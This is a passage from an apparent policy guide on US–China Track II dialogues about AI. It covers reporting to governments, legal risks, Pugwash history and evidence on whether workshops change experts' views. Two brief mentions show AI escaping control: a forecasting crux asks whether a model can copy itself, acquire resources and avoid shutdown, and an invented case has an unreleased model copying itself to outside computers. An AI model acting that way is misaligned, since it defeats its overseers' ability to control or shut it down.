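The draft leaves out what should happen if a model fails the test. The facilitator knows the group would split over this, so she should tell them the omission is deliberate and record it in a note. Otherwise some signatories will tell journalists that a failed test means no release, and others will deny it.

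The translator also has to choose a Chinese word for "approved". *Pizhun* often refers to permission from an authority, while *tongyi* simply means agreed to. With *pizhun*, Chinese readers might think a government official has to approve each action.

### Signs that a text is the convener's own

One warning sign is a statement that closely resembles what the convener wanted before the meeting. The Oxford statement called for registration of powerful models, independent safety audits and monitoring of large data centers. In their guide for organizers, Guest, Aird and Heide suggested discussing measures close to all three. The resemblance doesn't prove that the organizers wrote the statement, because many people working on AI policy in 2023 favored similar measures.

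It is also suspicious if the convener's staff make up a large share of the signatories. In Venice, six of the 31 signatories were staff or leaders of the organizing groups. Demands for money deserve the same attention. The Oxford and Venice statements both called for much more spending on AI safety research, the field in which many of the signatories work. They may be right that the field needs the money, but readers should know that they could benefit from it.

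The change of subject in London is some evidence against the suspicion that IDAIS participants merely sign what the organizers already believed. A published list of changes between the first and last drafts would be much better evidence. If the organizers won't publish one, a journalist or funder can ask a signatory from each country to name a sentence that changed because they objected.

Conveners who already know what they want to say can publish an open letter and invite people to sign it. In its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, for example, the Center for AI Safety asks the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Readers of an open letter do not assume that its signatories worked out the wording together.

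## Reporting to governments without gathering intelligence

Officials can read a workshop's published statement, but the experts also raise ideas and doubts that it leaves out. The organizers have to decide how much of this to tell governments. The meeting will have little effect on policy unless some officials learn what the experts discussed. But if one government learns which participant criticized his own ministry, or how well an unreleased model performs, the organizers have gathered intelligence for it, whether or not they meant to. Participants who find out will not come back, and some participants could lose their jobs or go to prison.

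### What governments already know

A negotiator who attended the Shaikh Group's 2023 meetings in Geneva told the Financial Times that the organizers had arranged them with the knowledge of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. This claim comes from one unnamed person, and a government can know about a meeting without approving it or receiving a report. Other people involved said that proposals from the talks fed into discussions around the UN Security Council's session on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. If they are right, some of the content also reached officials. Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing on the details.

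Some participants report in public. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. He discusses the prospects for renewed official talks between the United States and China, and the two countries' shared concerns about cyber and biological risks. Officials in both countries can listen to the episode, and so can his counterparts in the dialogue.

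Older dialogues advertise their access to governments. British Pugwash (2025), a national branch of the Pugwash conferences, lists channels "to the highest levels of government" among the benefits of its mostly off-the-record meetings. Scientific Russia, a science news site, reports that ideas from Pugwash talks go to heads of government, although the scientists never claim to represent a country. Both descriptions come from admirers, but they show that reporting to governments was part of the purpose.

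Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who defended official talks in July 2026. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Diplomats at official talks expect this kind of scrutiny, because they are sent to represent their governments and know that the other side will study what they say. An engineer at an unofficial workshop does not represent a government and cannot say that she was following instructions.

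### Pugwash and its governments

Historians can now read many of the files on the early Pugwash conferences, and Fabian Lüscher describes the Soviet side in a collection of archival studies edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). The Communist Party's Central Committee approved all four members of the Soviet delegation to the first conference, in 1957. Vladimir Pavlichenko officially came as translator and aide to the delegation's leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The Soviet delegates to the second conference, in 1958, carried twelve pages of directives that covered almost every turn the discussion might take.

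Topchiev's own reports varied in how much they disclosed about other people. After the first conference he told the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that Americans and Soviets had disagreed fiercely about politics. He did not elaborate, but stressed that scientists from different systems could find a common language. This gave his superiors a general account and a reason to allow another meeting.

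Topchiev was more specific about Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist. In 1959 Szilard wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and enclosed his latest Pugwash paper. Topchiev forwarded the paper with a covering letter to the Central Committee, in which he wrote that Szilard was in effect proposing a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. Topchiev betrayed no confidence by forwarding the paper, since Szilard had wanted Khrushchev to read it, but Szilard had no say in how Topchiev described it.

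Even a casual question could end up on file. In October 1956, at a small meeting in Wales to plan the conferences, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked Topchiev about the uprising that had just begun in Hungary. Topchiev recorded the question in his notes, along with his evasive answer that he had no Soviet newspapers to go by. Outsiders could read such files decades later. In a review for ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista recalls gaining access to the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Soviet foreign ministry.

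American participants reported home as well. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the 1958 conference as a member of President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. On his return he told the committee and the president that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger the United States. After the 1960 conference in Moscow he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a ban. Paul Rubinson, who studied the American group's papers for the same collection, also found that the State Department "discreetly" briefed American participants. The department sent no official representative, which made it easier to disown a conference that went badly.

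Other governments wanted more than reports. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked which Americans were going to that year's conference and whether the US government planned to plant official views in it.

There is less evidence about American intelligence than about the KGB. In 1967 the New York Times revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly funded many student, academic and research organizations. Bernard Feld, the physicist who led the American Pugwash group, assured two colleagues that the foundations the agency used as fronts had turned the group down. One of the colleagues, Eugene Rabinowitch, thought the group might once have received $3,500 from a fund that later passed on CIA money, but he knew of no attempt by the agency to influence Pugwash. The letters show worry about CIA money but don't mention any CIA spying, though the scientists might not have known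 if there was any.

A government can influence a dialogue simply because the organizers want it to keep listening. In 1964 Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, complained to Feld that a Pugwash statement was one-sided and served Soviet propaganda. The physicist Alvin Weinberg advised Feld to take the complaint seriously, because Pugwash was most useful when it could try out ideas that the department was still discussing informally. At the next conference, in Venice, Feld felt that Washington was testing the group. He admitted afterwards that, although nobody had ordered him to, he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would.

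### Where reporting becomes intelligence gathering

The Chatham House Rule does not stop anyone from reporting to a government, because it protects only people's identities and affiliations. An expert who described two days of discussion to her ministry without naming anyone would not break the rule. The ministry may be able to fill in the missing names, since Guest and colleagues think organizers cannot keep them from governments.

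Organizers therefore need a stricter line for their own reports, based partly on the type of content.

| Content | May the organizers report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General ideas, including disagreements | Yes | Governments can use an argument without knowing who made it. |
| Views attributed to a person | Only if that person agrees in writing | A view that is welcome in one capital may end a career in the other. |
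| Facts about persons | No | They add nothing to policy but could help an agency recruit or pressure someone. |
| Unpublished technical facts | No | They may reveal a country's capabilities or break its laws. |

Szilard's memories of Pugwash show that this line keeps useful information from governments. In *Leo Szilard*, an account of the first conference, he recalls fearing that the Soviet scientists would repeat their government's public views, which would have left the Americans little choice but to do the same. He learned more from informal talks, where a man could answer with a frown or a smile, than from the public sessions. An official trying to judge whether a proposal has a chance would want to know about the frown, but reporting it could harm the man who frowned, so the organizers have to leave it out.

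Who asked for the information also matters. Suppose an agency asks a facilitator, before the workshop, which of the Chinese experts speak good English. The answer would help the agency decide whom to approach, even though it sounds harmless and anyone at dinner could learn it. Once the facilitator agrees to find out, she is working for the agency, and every friendly question she asks becomes suspect. The same would be true if the agency wanted to know something as general as how many participants favored mandatory incident reports.

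A ministry can still suggest a subject for discussion if it agrees to be named and the organizers share the suggestion with everyone. The participants then know who is interested and can decide what to say.

### The law in outline

Both countries have laws that no reporting policy can waive, so organizers need a lawyer in each to check the current texts.

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority if the aim is to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Only two prosecutions are known, both in the nineteenth century, and neither led to a conviction. Critics of a dialogue are more likely than prosecutors to invoke the act. Still, an American organizer who urged a Chinese ministry to resist American export controls would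 come close to what the act prohibits.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register with the US Justice Department if they carry out political activities in the United States at the request, or under the direction, of a foreign government, organization or individual. The act exempts academic and scientific work, but not when it involves political activities. An American who takes a workshop's proposals to Congress because she believes in them is much less likely to have to register than one who goes because her Chinese co-convener asked her to.

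American export controls also apply to conversation. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign national, even in California, is exporting it under the regulations and may need a license. Published information is generally exempt, but describing a technique at a closed workshop does not count as publishing it. The same controls apply to a note that the organizers send to Beijing.

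China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, protects state secrets as well as other documents and data related to "national security and interests", which the law does not define precisely. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields in which secrets may arise. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which rank below state secrets but could still do harm if they leaked. A Chinese engineer may therefore be unable to tell whether a fact about her laboratory is safe to mention. If a foreign facilitator writes it down and passes it to their own government, a careless remark may become evidence against the engineer, and the facilitator could also face an accusation.

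### A reporting policy

For a workshop with an American and a Chinese co-convener, six rules are enough:

1. The invitation tells participants that the organizers will write a note for both governments, which offices will receive it and when.
2. Both governments receive the same note in English and Chinese on the same day. Each co-convener delivers it to its own government, and the first line names all the recipients.
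3. Participants read the note before it goes out. They may strike out anything that identifies them or reveals an unpublished technical fact.
4. The organizers accept no questions set by an agency, and tell the group if an agency approaches them.
5. The organizers disclose all official funding, including money that comes through a foundation or contractor.
6. An organizer who briefs an official in person adds nothing to the note, and offers the other government the same briefing.

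If each co-convener delivers the note to its own government, no American has to approach a Chinese ministry and no Chinese professor has to approach the US embassy, which reduces the legal risk for both. Guest and colleagues suggest that a public summary could show each country that experts in the other are worried too, so that neither neglects safety because it expects the other to. A private note can do some of this, but only if each government knows that the other has read it, which is another reason to name the recipients.

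Participants' right to strike material from the report needs a limit, or one of them could remove every argument that embarrasses his country. If the draft says "an engineer from a Shanghai company doubted this", he may delete the reference to the engineer, but the report must still record that the claim was doubted.

Facilitators disclose their funding so that participants can allow for a ministry's influence when it helps pay for a workshop. In 1967 Feld noticed that the State Department's support for Pugwash fluctuated, and wondered what this would mean if the group came to depend on the department's goodwill for money.

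The organizers cannot promise to defy a court, and a court order may forbid them to tell the group about the order. They should explain this in the invitation. They can reduce the danger by keeping few records, so that there is less to seize. Once the participants have approved the joint note, the facilitators can destroy their own notes.

Officials may find such a note dull, and some will privately ask a facilitator they know what really happened. She can offer to put them in touch with participants who have agreed to talk. Officials who want to hear the discussion themselves can ask both co-conveners to hold a Track 1.5 meeting next time, with equal numbers of officials from each country.

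### Eight items from one meeting

At the end of the invented Singapore workshop on AI incidents, the facilitators have eight items in their notes and have to decide which to report.

| Item | Report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts thought 24 hours was long enough for a first alert but too short for an explanation. | Yes | It is a general idea that both governments can use. |
| The group could not agree on whether a near miss counts as an incident. | Yes | Officials need to know about disagreements too. |
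| A published study of near misses changed several people's minds. | Yes | Anyone can read the study, so the note gives its title. |
| An American professor proposed that each country name a person to call about incidents. | Yes, with his name | He agreed in writing. |
| Dr. Lin called her own ministry's draft rule unworkable. | No | The remark could cost her her job. |
| An engineer is unhappy at work and wants to move abroad. | No | Only a recruiter or a security service would have a use for this. |
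| An engineer let slip how many chips her company used to train an unreleased model. | No | The figure is an unpublished technical fact, and she broke the ground rules by mentioning it. |
| Five Americans and three Chinese experts favored mandatory reports. An embassy had asked a facilitator to count. | No | The facilitator should have refused to count for one government. |

Officials ought to hear one idea in Dr. Lin's criticism, but removing her name would not protect her if she was the only participant who had worked on the draft. The facilitators can instead write that a rule would fail if it required laboratories to explain an incident before they had investigated it. They should include this only if others also discussed the problem, and Dr. Lin should see the sentence first.

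The vote count would have been harmless if the group had asked for it. Once the participants know about the embassy's request, they could still decide to take a fresh count and include the result in the note for both governments. With only seven experts from each country, they may prefer not to. If a Chinese ministry learns that three of its seven experts favored mandatory reports, it may try to find out who they were.

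The case would be harder if the engineer had let slip that the unreleased model copied itself to outside computers last month and that her company told nobody. Under the policy, the facilitators would leave this out of the note, although many people in both countries might want to know. They should urge her to report it to her own country's authorities and offer to help her do so. If they quietly told the other government, they might reveal a danger, but they would harm the one person who had been candid about it. Engineers at later meetings would also have a strong reason to hide their accidents.

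The invitation can make an exception for an immediate threat to life, as long as everyone knows about the exception beforehand. Broadening it to cover anything that might eventually contribute to an AI catastrophe would be a mistake, because it could then apply to most of what the engineers know. Organizers who fear such a catastrophe will want this anyway.

### When one side has to report home

A skeptic in Washington could object that equal reporting is unrealistic. If all seven Chinese experts have to report to an employer or ministry and only one of the Americans does, both governments receive the organizers' note, but Beijing also receives seven private accounts and Washington only one. The Soviet delegation's directives and its KGB monitor support the objection, as do the reporting duties a Chinese host may have.

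Some participants may also be unable to disclose a duty to report to their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. Pavlichenko's colleagues at Pugwash had only his official title to judge from. A rule that participants must disclose their reporting duties will therefore miss the most important ones.

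The skeptic is right that the two governments will not end up equally informed, but the organizers would make matters worse if they gave Washington a private report to compensate. The Chinese experts would then be unwitting sources for a foreign government, and they would face far greater personal risk than the Americans. The flow of information is also less one-sided than the skeptic suggests. Wiesner reported to a president and to the State Department, and Americans with security clearances today have to report some of their foreign contacts.

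Reports home are also part of the reason to meet. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, whose memoirs Lüscher cites, thought that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government while Western scientists spoke for themselves. He still considered the contact an advantage because it gave direct access to the people who made Soviet policy. An American who wants her argument to reach a minister in Beijing should expect a Chinese colleague to write it down, but she can fairly object if he also notes that she seemed tired and quarreled with her director.

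Facilitators can promise that the organizers will tell both governments the same things. They should not promise that both governments will know the same things, because they cannot control what participants write in their own reports. They can advise everyone to assume that someone present will send home a fuller account than the organizers do.

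## Evidence on whether facilitation changes experts' thinking

Organizers who send a workshop's ideas to two governments assume the experts learned something worth reporting. People who run dialogues often say the participants came to understand each other better. That statement combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose an American engineer arrives at a workshop convinced that Chinese laboratories skip safety tests because they don't care about safety. A Chinese participant explains that the laboratories have too few chips to do both testing and training, so they have to choose. The American has learned something if she can explain this afterwards and couldn't before. She has retained it if she still thinks of it six months later, when a Chinese model fails in public and her colleagues call its makers reckless. She has used it if she tells those colleagues about the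 chips. The facilitator caused this only if the American would not have learned the same thing over dinner with the same people.

Rouhana argues that a workshop can have an effect outside the room only if participants learn something, retain it and use it. In 2000 he found only anecdotal evidence that workshops achieved any of these.

### How insights fade

Rouhana and Kelman's continuing workshop ran for several years, and a joint Israeli–Palestinian working group met periodically for more than three years. At each meeting, Rouhana saw signs that members could not always apply what they had learned earlier to the latest events, especially when relations outside the meetings had been bad. He calls this "unlearning", and the groups often had to learn the same things again.

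His explanation is that when a bomb goes off or a government announces a new policy during a workshop, a member of the other side is there to explain how their side sees it. At home, people hear only their own side's explanation from newspapers and colleagues, day after day. Those who hold on to an insight may keep quiet about it for fear of being accused of siding with the enemy. Others add so many qualifications to make it acceptable that little of it is left.

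This is a facilitator's impression, not a measurement, and Rouhana doesn't count how many participants forgot what they had learned. But he was describing the weaknesses of his own workshops, so his account deserves more trust than a facilitator's report of success. The forgetting also means that a questionnaire given on the last afternoon will overstate how much change lasts. Organizers of an AI dialogue that meets once a year, with months of news about chip controls in between, should expect participants to spend part of each meeting regaining the understanding they had reached at the last one.

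### Experiments and follow-up studies

Ronald Fisher's 1983 review, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, covered uses of the method in organizations, communities and international disputes. Fisher thought the applications were promising but the supporting research lacked rigor, and he warned against assuming too early that the method had been shown to work.

Some of the more rigorous research since then has used simulated disputes. In *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) compared three ways of preparing pairs of negotiators (students, according to Rouhana) to discuss issues that involved both values and interests. "Values-first" pairs did exercises to understand their differences in values before they negotiated, which resembles what a workshop facilitator asks people to do. "Interests-first" pairs could leave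 values aside and concentrate on their interests. In a third set of pairs, each person's interests followed directly from their values, but the preparation did nothing to help them understand those values.

The values-first and interests-first pairs both resolved more issues than the third set, and their view of the negotiating climate improved more. The values-first pairs were also more cooperative than the interests-first pairs in moving away from their opening positions. So the exercises in understanding helped, and so did separating interests from values. A facilitator who postpones an argument about values may get as many issues settled as one who explores it.

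It is also unclear what made the exercises work. *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution* (Druckman and Broome, 1991), a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier study, reports two experiments with a simulated dispute that resembled the one between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Reducing either negotiators' familiarity with the other side or their liking for it made them less willing to compromise. Druckman and Broome suggest that the earlier benefit of facilitation may have come from the combination of familiarity and liking. If so, informal time together might achieve part of what organizers credit to skilled analysis, for much less money.

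Druckman (1992), in *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility*, studied people who were closer to being experts. He tested a simulated international conference on environmental regulation with young scientists at a research institute outside Vienna and with trainee diplomats. Drawing on earlier studies, he expected agreement to be easier when the sides had studied the issues together, and harder when each had prepared its strategy alone. But he thought the effects of preparation might wear off later in a negotiation. This would be the problem Rouhana noticed, but within a single set of talks.

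Field studies deal with real conflicts, but their participants are mostly young people or members of the general public. Rouhana describes how, each year from 1984 to 1988, Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish high school students who had attended workshops with students who had not. Attitudes improved in some years and got worse in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that major political events might explain the changes better than the workshops did. They also thought their questionnaires had missed much of what the students gained. They may be right, but an organizer could use that argument to excuse almost any disappointing result.

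*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) reports a more encouraging outcome. A year after a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, participants showed more empathy toward members of the other ethnic group than two control groups did. They also gave more money to help poor children of that group. The donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because they cost participants money. Still, sympathy for poor children is very different from understanding why a rival laboratory releases its models early.

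The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) concluded from a later randomized experiment in Sri Lanka, along with interviews and other qualitative work, that reconciliation programs may do little in the short run to prevent mass atrocities, though they may lay the groundwork for reducing the risk later. This is compatible with the earlier Sri Lankan result, because a program can make its participants kinder without reducing the risk of mass atrocities.

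Researchers can also compare one workshop with another. In Israel, psychologists gave 508 people one of three five-hour courses, all presented as leadership workshops, and followed them through six months of frequent violence. One course taught that groups can change, one had participants practice taking other people's perspectives, and one, the neutral comparison, covered ways of coping. This design comes closest to isolating what a facilitator does, because everyone takes a course and only the content differs.

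In *Redefining Success in Arab–Jewish Dialogue Groups*, Brenner and Friedman (2015) question what such studies should measure. They examined three groups in the United States in depth, without a comparison group. They consider a dialogue successful when members accept that the others see things differently while keeping their own views, when the effects reach relatives and neighbors, and when people can stay in a relationship without resolving the conflict. By this standard, an expert could benefit greatly from a workshop without changing any opinions.

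| Study | Who took part | Compared with | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman and colleagues | Students in a simulation | Two other kinds of preparation | During and after the negotiation |
| Druckman and Broome | Negotiators in a simulation | Less familiarity or less liking | Before, during and after |
| Bargal and Bar | Arab and Jewish high school students | Students who did not attend | Five yearly rounds |
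| Malhotra and Liyanage | Sri Lankans from different ethnic groups | Two control groups | A year later |
| Brenner and Friedman | Members of three dialogue groups | Nobody | Qualitative study |

None of these studies tested senior specialists on the subject of their own work. People who have published on a question for twenty years may be less likely to change their minds than students who learned their position from a briefing sheet that morning.

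### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict, ran the study closest to an expert workshop on AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024.

The project followed a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events within two years. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics said the two groups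 had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more help.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 participants for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

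The moderators did much of what a workshop facilitator does. They identified the main disagreements, opened a discussion of each on a private forum, and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group. The moderators ran about 35 of these calls. They asked each person to summarize the other's view, then had the pair look for questions that might resolve their disagreement. They also arranged three sessions where skeptics could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

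Participants forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' median at the start and about 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and newspapers covered the reaction to it heavily during the project. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered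 them, and one corrected a typing error.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. The concerned participants could explain that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every person is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics could explain that progress had been faster than predicted and that nobody knew how to make AI systems reliably pursue human aims. However, it was the institute's own researchers who judged the lists to be similar, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

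Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's minds and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

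Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and thinks that some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it did not, and

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

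A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. If an organizer hopes that one good workshop will bring him to 5 percent, the skeptic himself must consider that outcome very unlikely.

The groups also needed different evidence, so a single presentation would not have addressed both. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on controlling AI. The skeptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of a real system seeking power, and they gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. Each group also thought it would learn a lot from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds. The researchers suspect this is mainly because it would mean the peers had seen something new.

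The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed more about the distant future. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included huge falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived.

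For facilitators, the most important finding is that experts can understand each other well and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. Kelman judged workshops by understanding, so he would not have called that a failure. But the study can't show that the moderators made no difference, because it had no comparison group that received the same reading without moderation. Without the moderators, the two sides might have moved further apart or stopped talking. The participants also disagreed as individuals rather than as members of rival states, which probably made candor easier than it would be between Americans and Chinese.

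The forecasts are out of date, and the 2023 figures are not a reliable guide to what either group believes today. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

### What later research adds

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues have since published a peer-reviewed paper on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration.

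For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars from 18 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. (Tetlock also worked on the AI project.) About 34 percent reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. One wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Conflicts were rare and mostly minor. One scholar said the work had been easier than usual because of the choice of mediator, and another had avoided quarrels by leaving the data analysis to a neutral co-author.

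These scholars had an advantage over participants in most workshops because they designed a study together and then had to face its results. The real rate of conflict is also probably higher than in this sample, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

Asking for a single probability may also hide what experts learn. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on at least one side and at most four. Your confidence that a star will come up could be one in six, and the plausibility of a star four in six. Suppose an expert arrives with a range like this and a colleague shows her that at least three sides have stars. Her range narrows to between three and four in six. If she had been giving the evaluator four in six all along, her answer wouldn't change, even though she had learned a good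 deal.

### Claims that workshops changed policy

Kelman argued in 1995 that his decades of workshops had contributed to the Oslo accords, the agreements that Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began signing in 1993. According to Rouhana, Kelman said the workshops had prepared people who could negotiate productively, supplied information and ideas, and helped create a political atmosphere in which both sides were open to a new relationship.

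The claim about people has the most support, since several members of Kelman's group did join official teams. But that shows only that he had succeeded in picking influential people, and the accords came from a separate secret channel in Norway. Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman and had reason to agree with him, found no clear empirical evidence for any of the three claims. He points to larger causes: the PLO was weaker after the Gulf War, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the confrontation with the Palestinians was putting a heavy strain on Israel. He does think that hundreds of unofficial meetings may have built support among the elites, which the Israeli government could draw on once it had decided, for its own reasons, to negotiate.

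In an NPR story republished by KPBS, Sarah Beran gives a more specific account of floating ideas about military talks in Track II meetings. She worked in the White House and could see what happened to the ideas, though when she told the story she was about to lead an organization that runs such dialogues. She doesn't claim that anyone in the room changed their mind, or that the military talks would have stayed suspended without the meetings.

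Jack Shanahan makes the boldest claim, that only Track II dialogue made the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons possible. He can testify that people in the dialogue discussed the subject, but he is less able to explain why two presidents agreed to a sentence that required neither of them to give up much. An official who drafted the sentence could give better evidence, particularly one who had never attended a workshop.

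Scott Kennedy, another participant in Track II dialogues, made a more modest claim, which is more persuasive for that reason. He told NPR that the dialogues could "buy time" and prepare for new contacts, but would not solve the biggest problems on their own.

A small calculation shows how much such testimony is worth. The figures are invented. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that a dialogue influenced an agreement. A participant is 90 percent likely to claim influence if there was some, and 60 percent likely to claim it if there was none, because people like to think their work mattered. Once he makes the claim, the probability rises to

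(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

Suppose a historian finds an official memo, dated before the agreement, that copies a phrase from the workshop's paper. If such a memo would turn up 30 percent of the time when there was influence and 3 percent of the time when there was none, the same formula gives a probability of influence of about 0.81. Testimony from people involved is useful, but one dated document can be stronger evidence than a dozen interviews.

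### Why good evidence is scarce

Organizers choose workshop participants partly because they are willing to listen, and Rouhana notes that many had come to see their enemies as human long before they were invited. Tolerance measured after a workshop may therefore reflect who was invited rather than what the workshop changed.

Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether a change in experts' thinking came from the workshop or from the news. The 2023 collaboration would have looked like a modest success if the researchers had reported only the forecasts and never asked participants for their reasons.

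Organizers usually judge their own work. They have donors to satisfy and years of effort to justify, but Rouhana thinks honest mistakes may do more damage than these motives. The workshop is often the facilitator's main contact with the conflict, so if twelve participants come to trust each other, she may report that trust between the two sides has grown, although millions of others took no part. Participants can be biased too, because people who have given up a week for something prefer to think it was worthwhile.

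Secrecy makes it harder to correct mistakes about what changed an expert's thinking. If nobody records the sessions, an outsider can't check whether an insight came from the facilitator, another participant or something the expert read.

Finally, workshops are too small for ordinary statistics. For a group measured before and after, the smallest average change that an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent threshold, is roughly

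2.8 × *s* ÷ √*n*,

where *n* is the number of people and *s* is the standard deviation of their individual changes, a measure of how much those changes vary. With 20 people this comes to 0.63*s*, and a correction for small samples raises it to about two thirds of *s*. If people's changes typically differ by 15 percentage points, the group has to move by an average of about 10 points before anyone can be fairly sure that it moved at all. With 11 people, the size of each group in the AI collaboration, the average change has to be more than nine tenths of *s*. A workshop could do real good and leave no detectable trace.

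### An evaluation an organizer could run

An organizer can't solve all these problems, but with a few thousand dollars and some patience she can do much better than a satisfaction survey. The invented Singapore workshop on AI incidents, which has 16 places, can serve as an example.

1. **Choose a comparison group.** The organizers approve 32 people instead of 16 and match them in pairs by country, job and opinion of AI risk. A coin decides which member of each pair comes now and which has a place at the next meeting. If they can't find 32, they can use people who accepted the invitation and then couldn't attend. This is weaker, because someone whose employer refused permission may differ from someone whose employer agreed.
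2. **Hire an outside evaluator** who has no part in the series and whose fee doesn't depend on the result. Before the workshop, she publishes what she will measure and promises to report it whatever she finds.
3. **Collect private forecasts three times**, before the agenda goes out, the day after the workshop and six months later. All 32 people fill in the same 20-minute form. It asks for forecasts that events will eventually prove right or wrong, with a lowest and highest reasonable figure for each.
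4. **Test understanding separately.** Each person writes a paragraph giving the best case for a view she rejects. Supporters of that view, who don't know who wrote it or when, grade it for accuracy.
5. **Ask about use.** At six months, the evaluator asks everyone for one occasion when they explained the other side's reasoning to a colleague. Where it is safe and the person agrees, she asks the colleague too.

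One forecast might be the chance that, within three years, an American and a Chinese laboratory will publicly confirm that they have exchanged an incident report. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| Group | Before | Day after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 20% | 35% | 28% |
| Did not attend | 20% | 25% | 26% |

Participants' scores rose by 15 points, while the comparison group's rose by 5 in the same period, perhaps because of news about the official talks. The workshop's estimated effect was therefore 10 points, though surveying only the participants would have put it at 15. Six months later the difference between the groups was 2 points, so most of the effect had faded.

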